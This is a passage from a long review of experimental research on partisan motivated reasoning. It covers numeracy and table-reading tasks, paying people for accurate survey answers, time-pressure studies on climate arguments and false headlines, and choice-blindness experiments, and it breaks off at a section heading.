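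The same complaint applies to the larger studies, though less strongly. Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people, mostly British. They had planned for 1,600 but ran out of money. Instead of gun control, their table covered whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants increased or reduced radicalisation. Participants read the table better when the answer suited their politics, and numeracy made no detectable difference to this effect. But the average participant got 5.37 of seven numeracy questions right, so the sample contained few people who were weak with numbers. Everyone had also researched the topic online for ten minutes beforehand, which may have changed how they approached the table.

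Maguire and colleagues tested 1,500 Americans in October 2020 with tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. These were among the most divisive questions in the country, yet Democrats and Republicans read the tables about equally well, and numeracy again made no difference to partisan bias. People's existing beliefs did seem to matter. One table, which the researchers meant to be neutral, was about whether a dry cough is more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu. Whatever the numbers showed, 86% of participants answered that it was. Hardly anyone has a political stake in that question, so this is a good example of people misreading a table without a preferred conclusion to protect.

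Other results are harder to classify. A 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues, with 3,000 people, found no general link between numeracy and political bias. Stagnaro and colleagues count this result as mixed, along with those of Strömbäck and colleagues and of Guay and Johnston. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) tested 1,000 Americans and also found no effect when they classified people by politics.

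Yu and Opfer had also asked participants beforehand what they thought gun control, or the skin cream, would do. Politics was a poor guide to these opinions. The correlation between being conservative and thinking that gun control increases crime was only 0.24. When the researchers analysed the results by prior opinion instead of politics, the original pattern reappeared, with numeracy helping more when the right answer agreed with what people already thought. The pattern also appeared for the skin cream, which 57% of the people asked about it had expected to make rashes worse. Skin cream is not a partisan issue, so prior beliefs seem to be responsible.

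That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers had not planned this analysis. Oddly, the more numerate participants also did worse than the less numerate ones on both topics when the right answer was that crime or rashes had decreased. Neither identity nor prior belief obviously explains this, so it is unclear how some of the participants were choosing their answers.

### Five issues and a probability sample

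Kahan had replied to the failures that a fair test needs a large sample that resembles the American public, not a small group of whoever was available. To meet this standard, Stagnaro and colleagues used a probability panel, in which researchers invite randomly chosen households to join instead of relying on volunteers. They checked beforehand with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment.

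Each participant gave an opinion on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They then took a nine-question numeracy test and read a table that used the original numbers. It compared cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. For gun control, the question was whether gun deaths had gone up or down.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer was congenial to their side. More numerate people also did better, and numeracy helped almost equally on congenial tables (coefficient 0.111) and uncongenial ones (0.110). If Kahan and colleagues had been right, it would have helped much less on uncongenial tables. If skill had no bearing on partisan bias, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 94% of the time (p = 0.94). A high p-value doesn't by itself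 prove that there is no effect, since a small or sloppy study can easily produce one, but the large sample and near-zero estimate here are much better evidence.

The results for gun control, the original topic, leaned in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The effect of a congenial answer was 19 points among people in the lower half of the numeracy scale and 2 points, not distinguishable from zero, among those in the upper half. But the interaction between numeracy and congeniality was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Of the five issues, only taxation leaned in the direction Kahan and colleagues would have predicted, and that result wasn't significant either (p = 0.069). A few fluctuations of this size are unremarkable across five issues.

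The best test so far therefore replicated the partisan bias but not its link with number skills. Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs could account for the bias. Among people whose prior beliefs agreed with the table to the same degree, a congenial answer still raised accuracy by 8.1 points. Agreement with prior beliefs raised it by another 6.1 points. Numeracy did not increase the influence of prior beliefs either, so the study did not support the explanation that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had offered for the original result.

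The 8.1 points suggest that something besides prior belief affected the answers, probably a wish to defend one's side, though survey questions measure beliefs only roughly. Prior beliefs can matter when people don't trust their own arithmetic, even though participants only had to say what the table showed, not whether it was true.

Suppose a voter who has no wish to protect any belief thinks that four out of five studies of gun bans will show less crime. The voter reads a table, does a hurried calculation, and finds that crime rose. The voter's calculations are right 70% of the time on tables like this. The chance that the table shows less crime and the voter miscalculated is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance that it shows more crime and the voter calculated correctly is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. So the table probably does show less crime (0.24 out of 0.38, or 63%), and the voter should overrule the calculation.

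A voter whose calculations are right 95% of the time should trust them, because the same sum then gives only a 17% chance that the table shows less crime. If this explanation is right, people with better number skills should be less biased. That is roughly what happened with gun control but not across the five issues together, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Kahan's theory is about people who are good at reasoning, but a numeracy test is only an indirect way to find out what reasoning does. People who are good with numbers may not have thought about the table any longer than others. To learn how extra thinking affects a given person, researchers have to change how long people think, as other experiments do.

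### Doing the sum for people

If skilled people are not especially biased, the bias may come from the difficulty of the task. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, with two experiments of about 1,000 non-Muslim British participants each. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants were scored on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures how strongly people favour tradition and strict authority. The main analyses included only the high and low scorers, about 320 people in each experiment.

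Every participant read the table twice. In the first experiment, the second reading came with a paragraph that explained how to work out the percentages and gave the results. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias barely shrank. The paragraph was dense, and many participants probably didn't read it.

In the second experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table. On the first reading, 64% of the high scorers had been right when extremism rose, the answer that suited them, and 31% when it fell. With the percentages, 64% were still right when it rose, and 62% were right when it fell. Low scorers, who preferred the opposite answer, improved on both versions, and the gap between their results on the two shrank from 19 points to 13.

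Some of this improvement may come from practice, because no group read the table twice without help. But the size of the change among high scorers is hard to explain by practice alone, which would presumably have helped on the congenial version too. The change fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only as far as they can justify it. It also suggests that few of the original wrong answers were deliberate shows of support for a side, since people doing that could have continued. Researchers can test this more directly by paying people for correct answers.

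Yu and Opfer tried another aid, drawing each row of the table as a line of fixed length, shaded to show what share of cities or patients had improved. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table, but people were still better at reading data that agreed with their prior beliefs. Presenting numbers more clearly reliably makes people more accurate, but whether it also reduces this bias seems to depend on how little work it leaves them to do.

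Gustafsson and colleagues didn't find that numerate people were more biased towards their own side, though with so few people in the main analyses they could easily have missed a modest effect. They did find that skilled people did worse on a political topic. In the first experiment, the most numerate participants were right 89% of the time about the skin cream but only 68% of the time about prayer rooms, while the least numerate did about equally badly on both. The second experiment showed a similar but smaller drop. This matches part of what Kahan and colleagues reported in 2017, that even their best participants did worse on guns than on cream. A controversial topic may well make people who are good with numbers use their skill less, without making them more partisan than anyone else.

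### Reflective people and the news

People rarely get political information from tables. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, asked 504 people in the UK to rate news messages on political and non-political topics, and collected 4,963 ratings. Participants favoured messages that suited them on both kinds of topic. The researchers then tested whether this bias was related to cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a quick answer, or to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Any links between these measures and the bias were probably small. On politics, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were, if anything, less biased, the opposite of what the motivated reflection account predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

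Findings from misinformation research are more mixed. In these studies, participants usually judge whether headlines are true, and researchers measure both how well they tell true headlines from false ones and how readily they call headlines true in general. If the motivated reflection account is right, analytical people should be especially ready to accept headlines that suit their politics and to dismiss the rest. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* describes an earlier analysis in which Batailler and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

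*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from many experiments in which people judged headlines. People who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but their judgments also depended more on whether a headline suited their politics. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a narrative review, argues similarly that analytic thinking usually protects people from false health claims but can make them more susceptible when they use it to defend an identity.

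The pooled result deserves more weight than any single headline experiment, including Batailler's, and it is the best current evidence for the motivated reflection account. It doesn't overturn the findings from the table, because judging a headline is a different task. The correct reading of a table doesn't depend on what the reader knows about guns, but someone judging whether a senator really said something outrageous has little to go on except their existing beliefs about senators of that party. Analytical people may make more use of those beliefs. To test this, researchers would have to measure the beliefs separately from party, as Stagnaro and colleagues did with the table.

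## Paying partisans for correct answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In 1988 a long-running national survey asked whether unemployment had got better or worse over those years. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats, according to figures that Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) cite in *You Cannot be Serious*.

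Those Democrats may have believed what they said. But some may have known that unemployment had fallen and disliked giving Reagan the credit, and others may have had no idea and guessed that a president they opposed had done badly. If they answered out of party loyalty or guessed, they had little belief for reflection to harden. Researchers have tried to find out which of these explains such answers by paying people for correct ones.

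### What small payments did

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid Americans small amounts for correct answers to questions such as how unemployment had changed under George W. Bush. In their first experiment, part of a large 2008 election survey, the payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the second, run online in 2012, they also offered some participants a smaller payment for answering "don't know". Paying only for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60%, and paying for both kinds of answer reduced it by about 80%.

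Paying for "don't know" as well as for correct answers helps because a reward for correct answers alone doesn't discourage cheering by partisans who have no idea of the answer. Suppose a question has five possible answers and the correct one earns $1. A partisan who thinks an uncongenial answer is 50% likely and the congenial one 20% likely gives up 30 cents on average by choosing the congenial one, so they will choose it only if cheering for their party is worth more than that to them. A partisan with no idea has a 20% chance with any answer, so they lose nothing by choosing the congenial one, however large the reward. If "don't know" pays 30 cents, a blind guess costs them 10 cents on average.

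A person who switches from a guess that favours their party to "don't know" stops adding to the gap without believing anything about unemployment, so the 80% doesn't mean that the parties mostly agree about the facts. The percentages may also be slightly too high, because Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which the parties had not differed in the unpaid group. Some of the remaining gaps in that group will have been large by chance, and those would have looked smaller in the paid group even if payment had no effect.

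Prior and colleagues ran similar experiments on nationally representative samples of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with time limits to discourage people from looking up the answers. In 2004, some participants earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third could earn $2, and another third got no money but read a message stressing that accurate answers were important to the researchers.

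Prior and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the share of uncongenial errors from the share of congenial ones. With Bush in office, a Republican who made the economy look too healthy made a congenial error, and so did a Democrat who made it look too weak. Over the two surveys, payment reduced the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. The 2008 results show what happened to the answers:

| Answers in 2008 (%) | No incentive | Accuracy message | $2 per correct answer |
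|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial error | 38.3 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| Correct | 33.2 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Uncongenial error | 28.4 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Bias (congenial minus uncongenial) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The message asking for accuracy reduced bias as much as the money did, but it hardly increased the number of correct answers. People mostly swapped wrong answers that favoured their own party for wrong answers that favoured the other. If many partisans had known the right answer and withheld it, the message should have brought it out. Some seem instead to have become suspicious of the answer that flattered their party and overcorrected. Money did somewhat better, raising correct answers by 4.2 points across the two surveys, so a few people probably knew more than they had let on, or could work out the answer when paid to. The 2008 groups had only 200 to 250 people each, so the differences between the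 columns are rough.

Half of the 2008 participants read questions that mentioned President Bush by name. Money and the message had about half as much effect on them as on the others, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Earlier surveys had found more partisan bias about the economy among people who knew more about politics, which is consistent with the motivated reflection account. Prior and colleagues found the same pattern when they offered no incentive, but it disappeared when they offered money or included a message asking for accurate answers. Knowledgeable people may simply have been better at recognising which answer suited their side.

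### Honesty or harder thinking

Payment could shrink the gap in two ways. It could stop expressive responding by making a show of support cost people money. Or it could replace a directional goal with an accuracy goal, so that people reason differently. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because Republicans hold the White House. This answer is biased but sincere. With money at stake, the same Democrat may notice that the rule is a poor one and look for a better one.

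If the gap is mostly expressive, surveys exaggerate how much the parties disagree, and people can still vote on the accurate beliefs they didn't report. Prior and colleagues called their findings good news for democracy partly for this reason. The findings are less encouraging if payment changes how people reason. Voters aren't paid for accuracy, so their unpaid answers may better reflect what they ordinarily think.

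One way to separate these is to vary when people learn about the money. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) contrasts two versions of the table task that Kahan and colleagues devised. Khanna and Sood showed participants the numbers before announcing a payment, which could still encourage people to report honestly what they had understood. The payment reduced bias among some partisans but not all, and the sample included few conservatives and no one with low numeracy.

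In May 2021, Chung and colleagues gave 3,050 Americans a table showing whether COVID-19 cases had risen or fallen in cities with mask mandates. Before showing the table, they offered two-thirds of the participants $1 for reading it correctly. Among those not offered money, the researchers estimated that the most committed partisans were roughly 17 percentage points more likely to be right when the table suited their side than when it didn't. Offering money in advance can affect both how carefully people read and how honestly they answer, so this design alone can't separate the two effects.

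A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear about the money before or after they read the table, and take the table away before the late announcement so nobody could redo the sum. If the late announcement shrank the gap as much as the early one, expressive responding would be the more likely explanation. If only the early announcement shrank it, people must have been reading the table differently.

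Another approach is to ask a question that almost nobody could sincerely get wrong. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's, the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. This is hard to explain except as expressive responding. But few political questions can be answered by looking at a photograph, so the method can't show how common such answers are elsewhere.

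People may also misreport a belief because they want to answer a different question. A diner who liked the food but hated the service may mark the food down if the survey asks only about food. Researchers can test for this by asking the question that people seem to want to answer. In surveys, partisans tend to classify opinions they agree with as facts, and they do so less if they can first say whether they agree. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (Graham and Yair, 2025) reports that this makes their answers less partisan but no more accurate. The accuracy message in 2008 had a similar effect.

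Across 44 American studies, treatments meant to reduce expressive responding shrank the partisan gap by about a quarter on average, and payment for correct answers shrank it by about a third. The effect was no larger among strong partisans or more educated people. Both explanations suggest it should be, because strong partisans have more reason to cheer for their party and a stronger directional goal, and educated people should be better at spotting the congenial answer. So the gap is partly an artefact of the survey, but it isn't clear how much of that part comes from people giving answers they don't believe.

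### Paying people to judge the news

Payment has a similar effect on judgments of news headlines. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje et al., 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans, some of whom were paid for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. The payments made people more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Most of the improvement came from people believing true news more when it suited the other party. Their belief in this news rose by a little under half a standard deviation.

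That could mean that people had privately believed those headlines but marked them down to support their side, or that they had dismissed them too quickly and looked again when money was at stake. The researchers also paid people to identify news that their political allies would like, which made them less accurate. So people's goals do seem to affect how they judge headlines, much as Kunda's account would predict. But about 70% of the bias remained when people were paid for correct answers. Some of this is probably prior belief, which a small reward gives people little reason to change, and some may be bias that a larger reward would have removed.

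### When partisans mean it

Reviewers have interpreted this evidence differently. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) concluded that partisan gaps often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, though they admitted that the source of the gaps is hard to identify. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) judged the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters to be limited and ambiguous. Both conclusions can be right, because a person who has never thought about the budget deficit and guesses in their party's favour is neither lying nor reporting a considered belief.

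Many commentators doubted that so many Republicans could believe fraud cost Trump the 2020 election, which makes the claim a hard test of whether people mean their survey answers. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, looked for pretence in four online surveys with almost 14,000 responses. They asked some people to set their feelings aside and answer honestly. They also gave some people a chance to express related sentiments, in case people were using the fraud question to express them. In a list experiment, they asked people only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and included the fraud claim on only some of the lists. The difference in the average count between the two groups shows what share of people believe the claim, and no individual's answer is revealed.

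None of these methods produced statistically significant evidence of expressive responding, and among Republicans no estimate was larger than two percentage points. But requests for honesty usually have small effects, and list experiments have yet to detect expressive responding in any American study, so they might have missed it here too.

Payment has the better record, but paying for the "right" answer about fraud would reward people for repeating what they think the researchers believe. Graham and Yair avoided this problem by letting people bet on predictions that would soon prove right or wrong, whatever the researchers thought. In late November 2020, Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would overturn the result, and in July 2021 that it would return him to office that August. About 80% of the Republicans who predicted in 2020 that Trump would overturn the result appeared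 to be sincere, as did more than 90% of those who predicted his reinstatement in 2021. Someone could expect Trump to return to office without believing the claims of fraud, so the bets test a related belief. Still, people would have little reason to lose money on a prediction they didn't believe.

The people who sincerely endorsed the fraud claim split about evenly between those who were confident of it and those who only thought it more likely than not. The less confident group would presumably be easier to persuade otherwise.

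After Trump won again in 2024, Democrats and Republicans swapped their views of the economy, with Republicans becoming much more positive and Democrats much more negative. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Matthew Graham tested whether people were cheering for their party rather than reporting their beliefs. In April and May 2025, he asked more than 2,800 Americans to forecast economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for getting a number right. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the money and 0.38 with it, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

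Graham's results don't rule out a small effect, and payment has had larger effects in other settings, cutting the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by about 70% in another recent experiment. In Graham's experiment, paid participants took longer and were more likely to leave the survey page, probably to look things up. But the thoughts they wrote down before answering were much the same as those of unpaid participants, and the parties' answers ended up about as far apart. Payment seems to have made people try harder without making them reason more even-handedly. Democrats and Republicans may simply have expected different things from Trump's policies, in which case honest efforts to forecast growth would still have led them to different numbers.

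## More time to think about climate arguments

Paying people may make them think harder, but it also changes what they stand to gain from each answer. Bago and colleagues instead randomly assigned some people to judge arguments about climate change under time pressure. Their experiments are among the most direct tests yet of the motivated reflection account.

### Ways to limit thinking

Experimenters can't prevent deliberation entirely, so they make it harder. A deadline works because deliberation usually takes longer than intuition. A memory task works because deliberation relies on working memory, which holds only a little information at once, and remembering a pattern uses some of it. Researchers can also make people think for longer. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), which compares how people and AI language models judge different ways of reasoning,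 describes an experiment that gave one group 12 seconds to respond and made another reflect for at least 20 seconds.

*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* notes that memory tasks and deadlines have not always produced the same results, so the two methods may not be interchangeable. Bago and colleagues used both at once, which probably limited thinking more than either would alone but makes it impossible to separate their effects.

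### Six arguments and a dot pattern

The researchers ran two studies, with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, and preregistered the second. Each participant rated six arguments from a website that collects real arguments on both sides of public debates. Three supported the view that humans are changing the climate in harmful ways, and three opposed it. Each argument had a supporting and an opposing version, and no participant saw both. For example, one supporting version cited records from tree rings, ice cores and corals to show that temperatures had recently risen faster than in any warming period for 1,700 years. The opposing version was that the warming was within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. None of the arguments mentioned a party, politician or policy.

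People in the quick condition saw five dots in a four-by-four grid for two seconds. They then had 28 seconds to read an argument and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100, while remembering the dot pattern. The researchers told them to give the first answer that came to mind. The background turned yellow three seconds before time ran out. Participants then picked the pattern they had seen from four options, and rated the same argument again with no time limit or memory task.

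People in the other condition rated each argument once, taking as much time as they liked. The main comparison is between their ratings and the quick group's first ratings. The quick group's second ratings were less useful because people tended to stay close to their first answers. Nobody told the unhurried group to think especially hard, so the experiment compares ordinary thinking with restricted thinking.

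Participants also stated their party preference on a six-point scale and said how far they agreed that human activity changes the climate. In the second study, they also rated how serious a risk climate change poses, and their two climate answers were averaged. Participants in the first study answered the questions about party and belief at the end, when the arguments might already have affected their answers. Those in the second answered them at the beginning, which might have reminded them of their position and made them want to seem consistent. The two studies had similar results, so neither problem is likely to explain them.

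### Judgments moved towards beliefs

On average, time to think made people more accurate. An earlier working paper by Bago and colleagues reports that it widened the gap between people's agreement with the arguments for human-caused climate change and with those against it, by 5.6 points in the first study and 5.4 in the second. The classical account predicts this, but the average combines movements in opposite directions. The next table shows agreement with the arguments *against* human-caused climate change among people with time to think, minus agreement among people in a hurry. Believers accept that humans are changing the climate, and deniers do not.

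| Reader | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| All believers | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All deniers | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republican deniers | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Thinking made believers more sceptical of these arguments and deniers more receptive to them. People became more accurate on average only because believers made up about 85% of the sample. In the first study, agreement fell by 8.1 points among believers and rose by 13.2 among deniers, an average fall of about 5 points across the whole sample. If half the sample had been deniers, the same shifts would have raised average agreement slightly.

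With extra time to think, Republican believers and Republican deniers moved in opposite directions. If they had used the time to defend their party, both groups should have agreed more with these arguments. In a statistical model that included both party and prior belief, thinking time did not increase the effect of party (p = 0.77 in the first study and 0.79 in the second), but it strongly increased the effect of prior belief (p < 0.0001 and p = 0.0007).

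In the first study, extra time to think widened the gap between strong believers and strong deniers by about 32 points, measured by how much more a person agreed with one kind of argument than with the other. It widened the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans by about 2 points.

Even after allowing for prior belief, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to the arguments against human-caused climate change, clearly in the first study and at the edge of statistical significance in the second (p = 0.051). But this difference was about as large in the hurried ratings as in the unhurried ones. Any effect of party on people's judgments of these arguments therefore seems to occur quickly, or before they read them.

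### Honest assessment or defence

Bago and colleagues concluded in their working paper that there was no evidence for motivated reasoning. The estimates were the same in the published article, but there they concluded only that the results don't favour the political version of motivated reasoning over other explanations. A denier who honestly weighs an argument against everything they have heard about climate change may give it the same rating as one who looks for reasons to think they were right all along. The second denier has a directional goal, but it needn't have anything to do with the Republican Party.

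The researchers still think honest assessment is the better explanation, partly because it is simpler. People also rely on their existing beliefs when they judge logic puzzles, where they have no side to defend. This is a reasonable argument for preferring honest assessment, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, since people could well behave differently when they care about the answer.

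Extra time made no detectable difference to how people rated the arguments *for* human-caused climate change, a result that none of the three accounts predicted. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 points among believers and deniers, and none was statistically significant. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard these arguments before and already knew what they thought of them.

Another 4,733 people rated how familiar each argument was, from 0 to 100. The arguments for human-caused climate change averaged 53.4, compared with 41.9 for those against it. Thinking time increased the influence of prior belief on ratings more for less familiar arguments (the correlation between familiarity and this increase was −0.64 across the arguments).

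The researchers reason that people defending their beliefs should have done so most over familiar arguments, where their beliefs are presumably strongest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who has argued about the climate for years can already answer the familiar points within 28 seconds. A new argument takes longer to rebut, whether the person is being honest or defensive.

A simpler possibility is that some people in the quick condition hadn't finished reading. The researchers chose the 28-second limit by timing 101 people who only had to read the arguments and click a button, which took them 27.3 seconds on average. A typical reader would have needed nearly all of that time just to read, even without a dot pattern to remember. But in the first study, people missed the deadline on only 6.1% of ratings, so many probably rated arguments they had only skimmed.

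Oddly, believers in the quick condition agreed more than deniers did with the arguments against human-caused climate change. Bago and colleagues take this to mean that people's intuitions did not match their beliefs. But an argument that cites temperature records and scientific journals may also look, at a glance, like one a believer would accept. Some of the effect of having time to think may therefore have come from understanding which side an argument was on. Familiar arguments would be easier to recognise from the first line, which would explain why time mattered less for them.

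This gives the motivated reflection account little support, because Republicans who had time to read properly still divided according to what they believed. But it makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from deliberation rather than reading.

### Where the beliefs came from

The experiments can't show how people acquired the beliefs they brought with them. A Republican may doubt climate change because of the news channels Republicans watch, or because accepting it would once have lost them friends. Party would then have shaped the belief, as Kahan argues, and thinking would have strengthened the belief's influence on new judgments. Bago and colleagues accept that party may have this indirect effect, although people also form beliefs in other ways, such as through their families or their experience of extreme weather.

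The working paper raised a related difficulty. Republicans may differ in what they think being a Republican involves, and perhaps only the deniers regard doubt about climate change as part of it. If so, the question about climate belief would measure the relevant identity better than the question about party did, and deniers who appear only to be consistent with their beliefs could be protecting that identity. But this account would be hard to test, because it counts a Republican's identity as important only when the Republican already holds the expected belief.

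The estimate for party is also rather imprecise. It was about 2 points in the first study, and its p-value implies a margin of error of around 15 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with an effect half the size of the one for prior belief. The figures for deniers are less certain than those for believers, because only about 15% of participants were deniers, or roughly 150 people in a study of 1,000.

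The studies measured agreement with arguments and did not ask people for their views on climate change both before and after thinking, so they don't show that anyone became more certain about climate change itself. But deniers who had thought about an argument against human-caused climate change were more likely to accept it than those who had glanced at it, which could make them harder to persuade.

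Bago and colleagues conclude that more careful thinking won't be enough to make people accept climate science. They recommend giving people accurate information over a long period, which might change the beliefs they use to judge later arguments. They didn't test this advice, but it follows more naturally from the belief-coherence account than from the motivated reflection account. The researchers add that if deniers are reasoning in good faith from false beliefs, most of the blame belongs to those who spread the misinformation.

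In *Motivated Reasoning*, presented at a conference in Budapest in June 2025, Bardeau (2025) announced a plan to repeat the original study with less risk of a biased sample, and then to extend it by manipulating people's motives. Bago and colleagues had varied how much people could think but only measured their party and beliefs, so the extension could help show what people use the extra time for. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

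### Thinking about false headlines

Results from research on false news look more encouraging. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked a total of 3,446 participants in two studies to judge true and false headlines. One false headline, meant to appeal to Democrats, claimed that a Pennsylvania federal court had granted authority to remove Trump from office. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection were generally less likely to believe false headlines, including ones that suited their politics. In the first study, the correlation between reflection and belief in false headlines that suited participants' politics was −0.25 among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Trump. Among those who preferred Trump, it was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The motivated reflection account predicted positive correlations in both groups.

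These were still comparisons between different people. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, therefore varied thinking directly, using much the same method as the later climate studies. In the main experiment, 1,012 online participants each judged whether 16 headlines from social media described something that had really happened. Half the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. One group first answered within seven seconds per headline while remembering a dot pattern, then answered again without either constraint. The other group answered once, in their own time.

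When people in the first group reconsidered, they believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones. They favoured headlines that suited their politics by about the same amount in their first and second answers (p = 0.96 for the difference). The comparison with the unhurried group fits the motivated reflection account even less well. Having more time made people less likely to believe false headlines, whichever side they suited, and more likely to believe true headlines that didn't suit their own side.

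On uncongenial headlines, people who had first answered in a hurry were still worse at telling true from false on their second attempt than people who had never been hurried, but there was no such difference on congenial headlines. The researchers don't explain this. It would be useful to know whether the result replicates, because outside a laboratory people often react to the other side's news before they think about it.

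Thinking made people more accurate about headlines whatever their politics, but its effect on how they judged climate arguments depended on what they already believed. The belief-coherence account may explain both results. Most adults know enough about American courts to doubt a headline saying that one has authorised the removal of a president, so the more they use that knowledge, the more likely they are to reject the headline. The climate arguments cited published studies, and few readers could check whether those studies gave a fair picture. Readers who thought longer had to rely mainly on their existing view of climate change, which was correct for believers and wrong for deniers.

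Pennycook and Rand found some evidence for this when they compared individual headlines. Reflective people were less likely to believe implausible headlines and more likely to believe plausible ones, regardless of how well the headlines suited their politics. A stronger test would use false headlines that most people find plausible. If the belief-coherence account is right, thinking about these headlines should make people less accurate.

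Participants in the 2020 experiment came from an online work platform and were not a representative sample. They also believed few of the false headlines, so the people most likely to fall for such stories may have been missing. Its results conflict with Sultan and colleagues' pooled data, in which analytical people relied more on whether a headline suited their politics. The results can differ because analytical people also differ from others in what they know, whereas the experiment changed only how much people could use what they knew. The experiment is therefore the better evidence on the narrow question of what thinking does.

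### Asking for more thought than usual

Limiting people's thinking shows what they lose when they reflect less than usual. It doesn't show that they would gain as much from reflecting more than usual, as people who advise others to "think harder" presumably hope.

Some experiments have changed how people think without imposing a deadline. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* describes four in which researchers told some participants that good decisions come from reason and others that they come from emotion, then asked them to judge headlines accordingly. Relying on emotion increased belief in false news. But this may be more because the emotion instructions made people careless than because the reason instructions made them careful, since most people probably think they are being logical already.

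Bayrak, Boyacioglu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Does Reflection Increase Accuracy Rather Than Bias*, tested a stronger intervention, training designed to reduce reasoning errors, in a preregistered experiment with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Members of both parties tended to believe false political news that suited their side, and the training did not reduce that belief. It made Democrats less willing to share false news but had no effect on Republicans' willingness.

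The researchers conclude that identity plays a large part in how people judge false news, and that reflection helps only some groups. The difference in sharing fits that conclusion, but the training's failure to change belief has other possible explanations. People may already have been thinking about the headlines as much as they usefully could, or the training may not have covered the kind of error that leads people to believe a made-up story. The motivated reflection account also predicts that the training would make partisans more likely to believe false news that suited them, rather than leave their beliefs unchanged.

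## Giving reasons for an answer one never gave

When people explain a political view and then hold it more firmly, it is hard to tell whether explaining it caused the change. They already believed the view and probably wanted it to be true, and either could have made them firmer. To isolate the effect of giving reasons, an experimenter would need people to sincerely defend a position that was not their own. A group at Lund University in Sweden did this with a card trick.

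### A trick with photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the person to explain the choice. Each person judged 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter instead used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face.

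People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed about as often when the two faces looked very different as when they looked similar, and somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that one's own recorded answer has been switched and then explaining the switched answer.

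People gave reasons for choosing faces they had actually rejected, and did so with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained their real choices. Some of their reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph. One person who had picked a blonde woman, but was then handed a picture of a dark-haired one, claimed to have chosen her for her dark hair. Other reasons reflected the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

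Nisbett and Wilson could show that the position of the stockings influenced shoppers as a group, but not that any one shopper's reason was wrong. Switching photographs can show that an individual is confabulating, because the person gives reasons for choosing a face they did not choose. But few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, recounts that James Moore and Patrick Haggard made this objection in 2006 and asked for a test with moral questions.

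### Switched morals and switched votes

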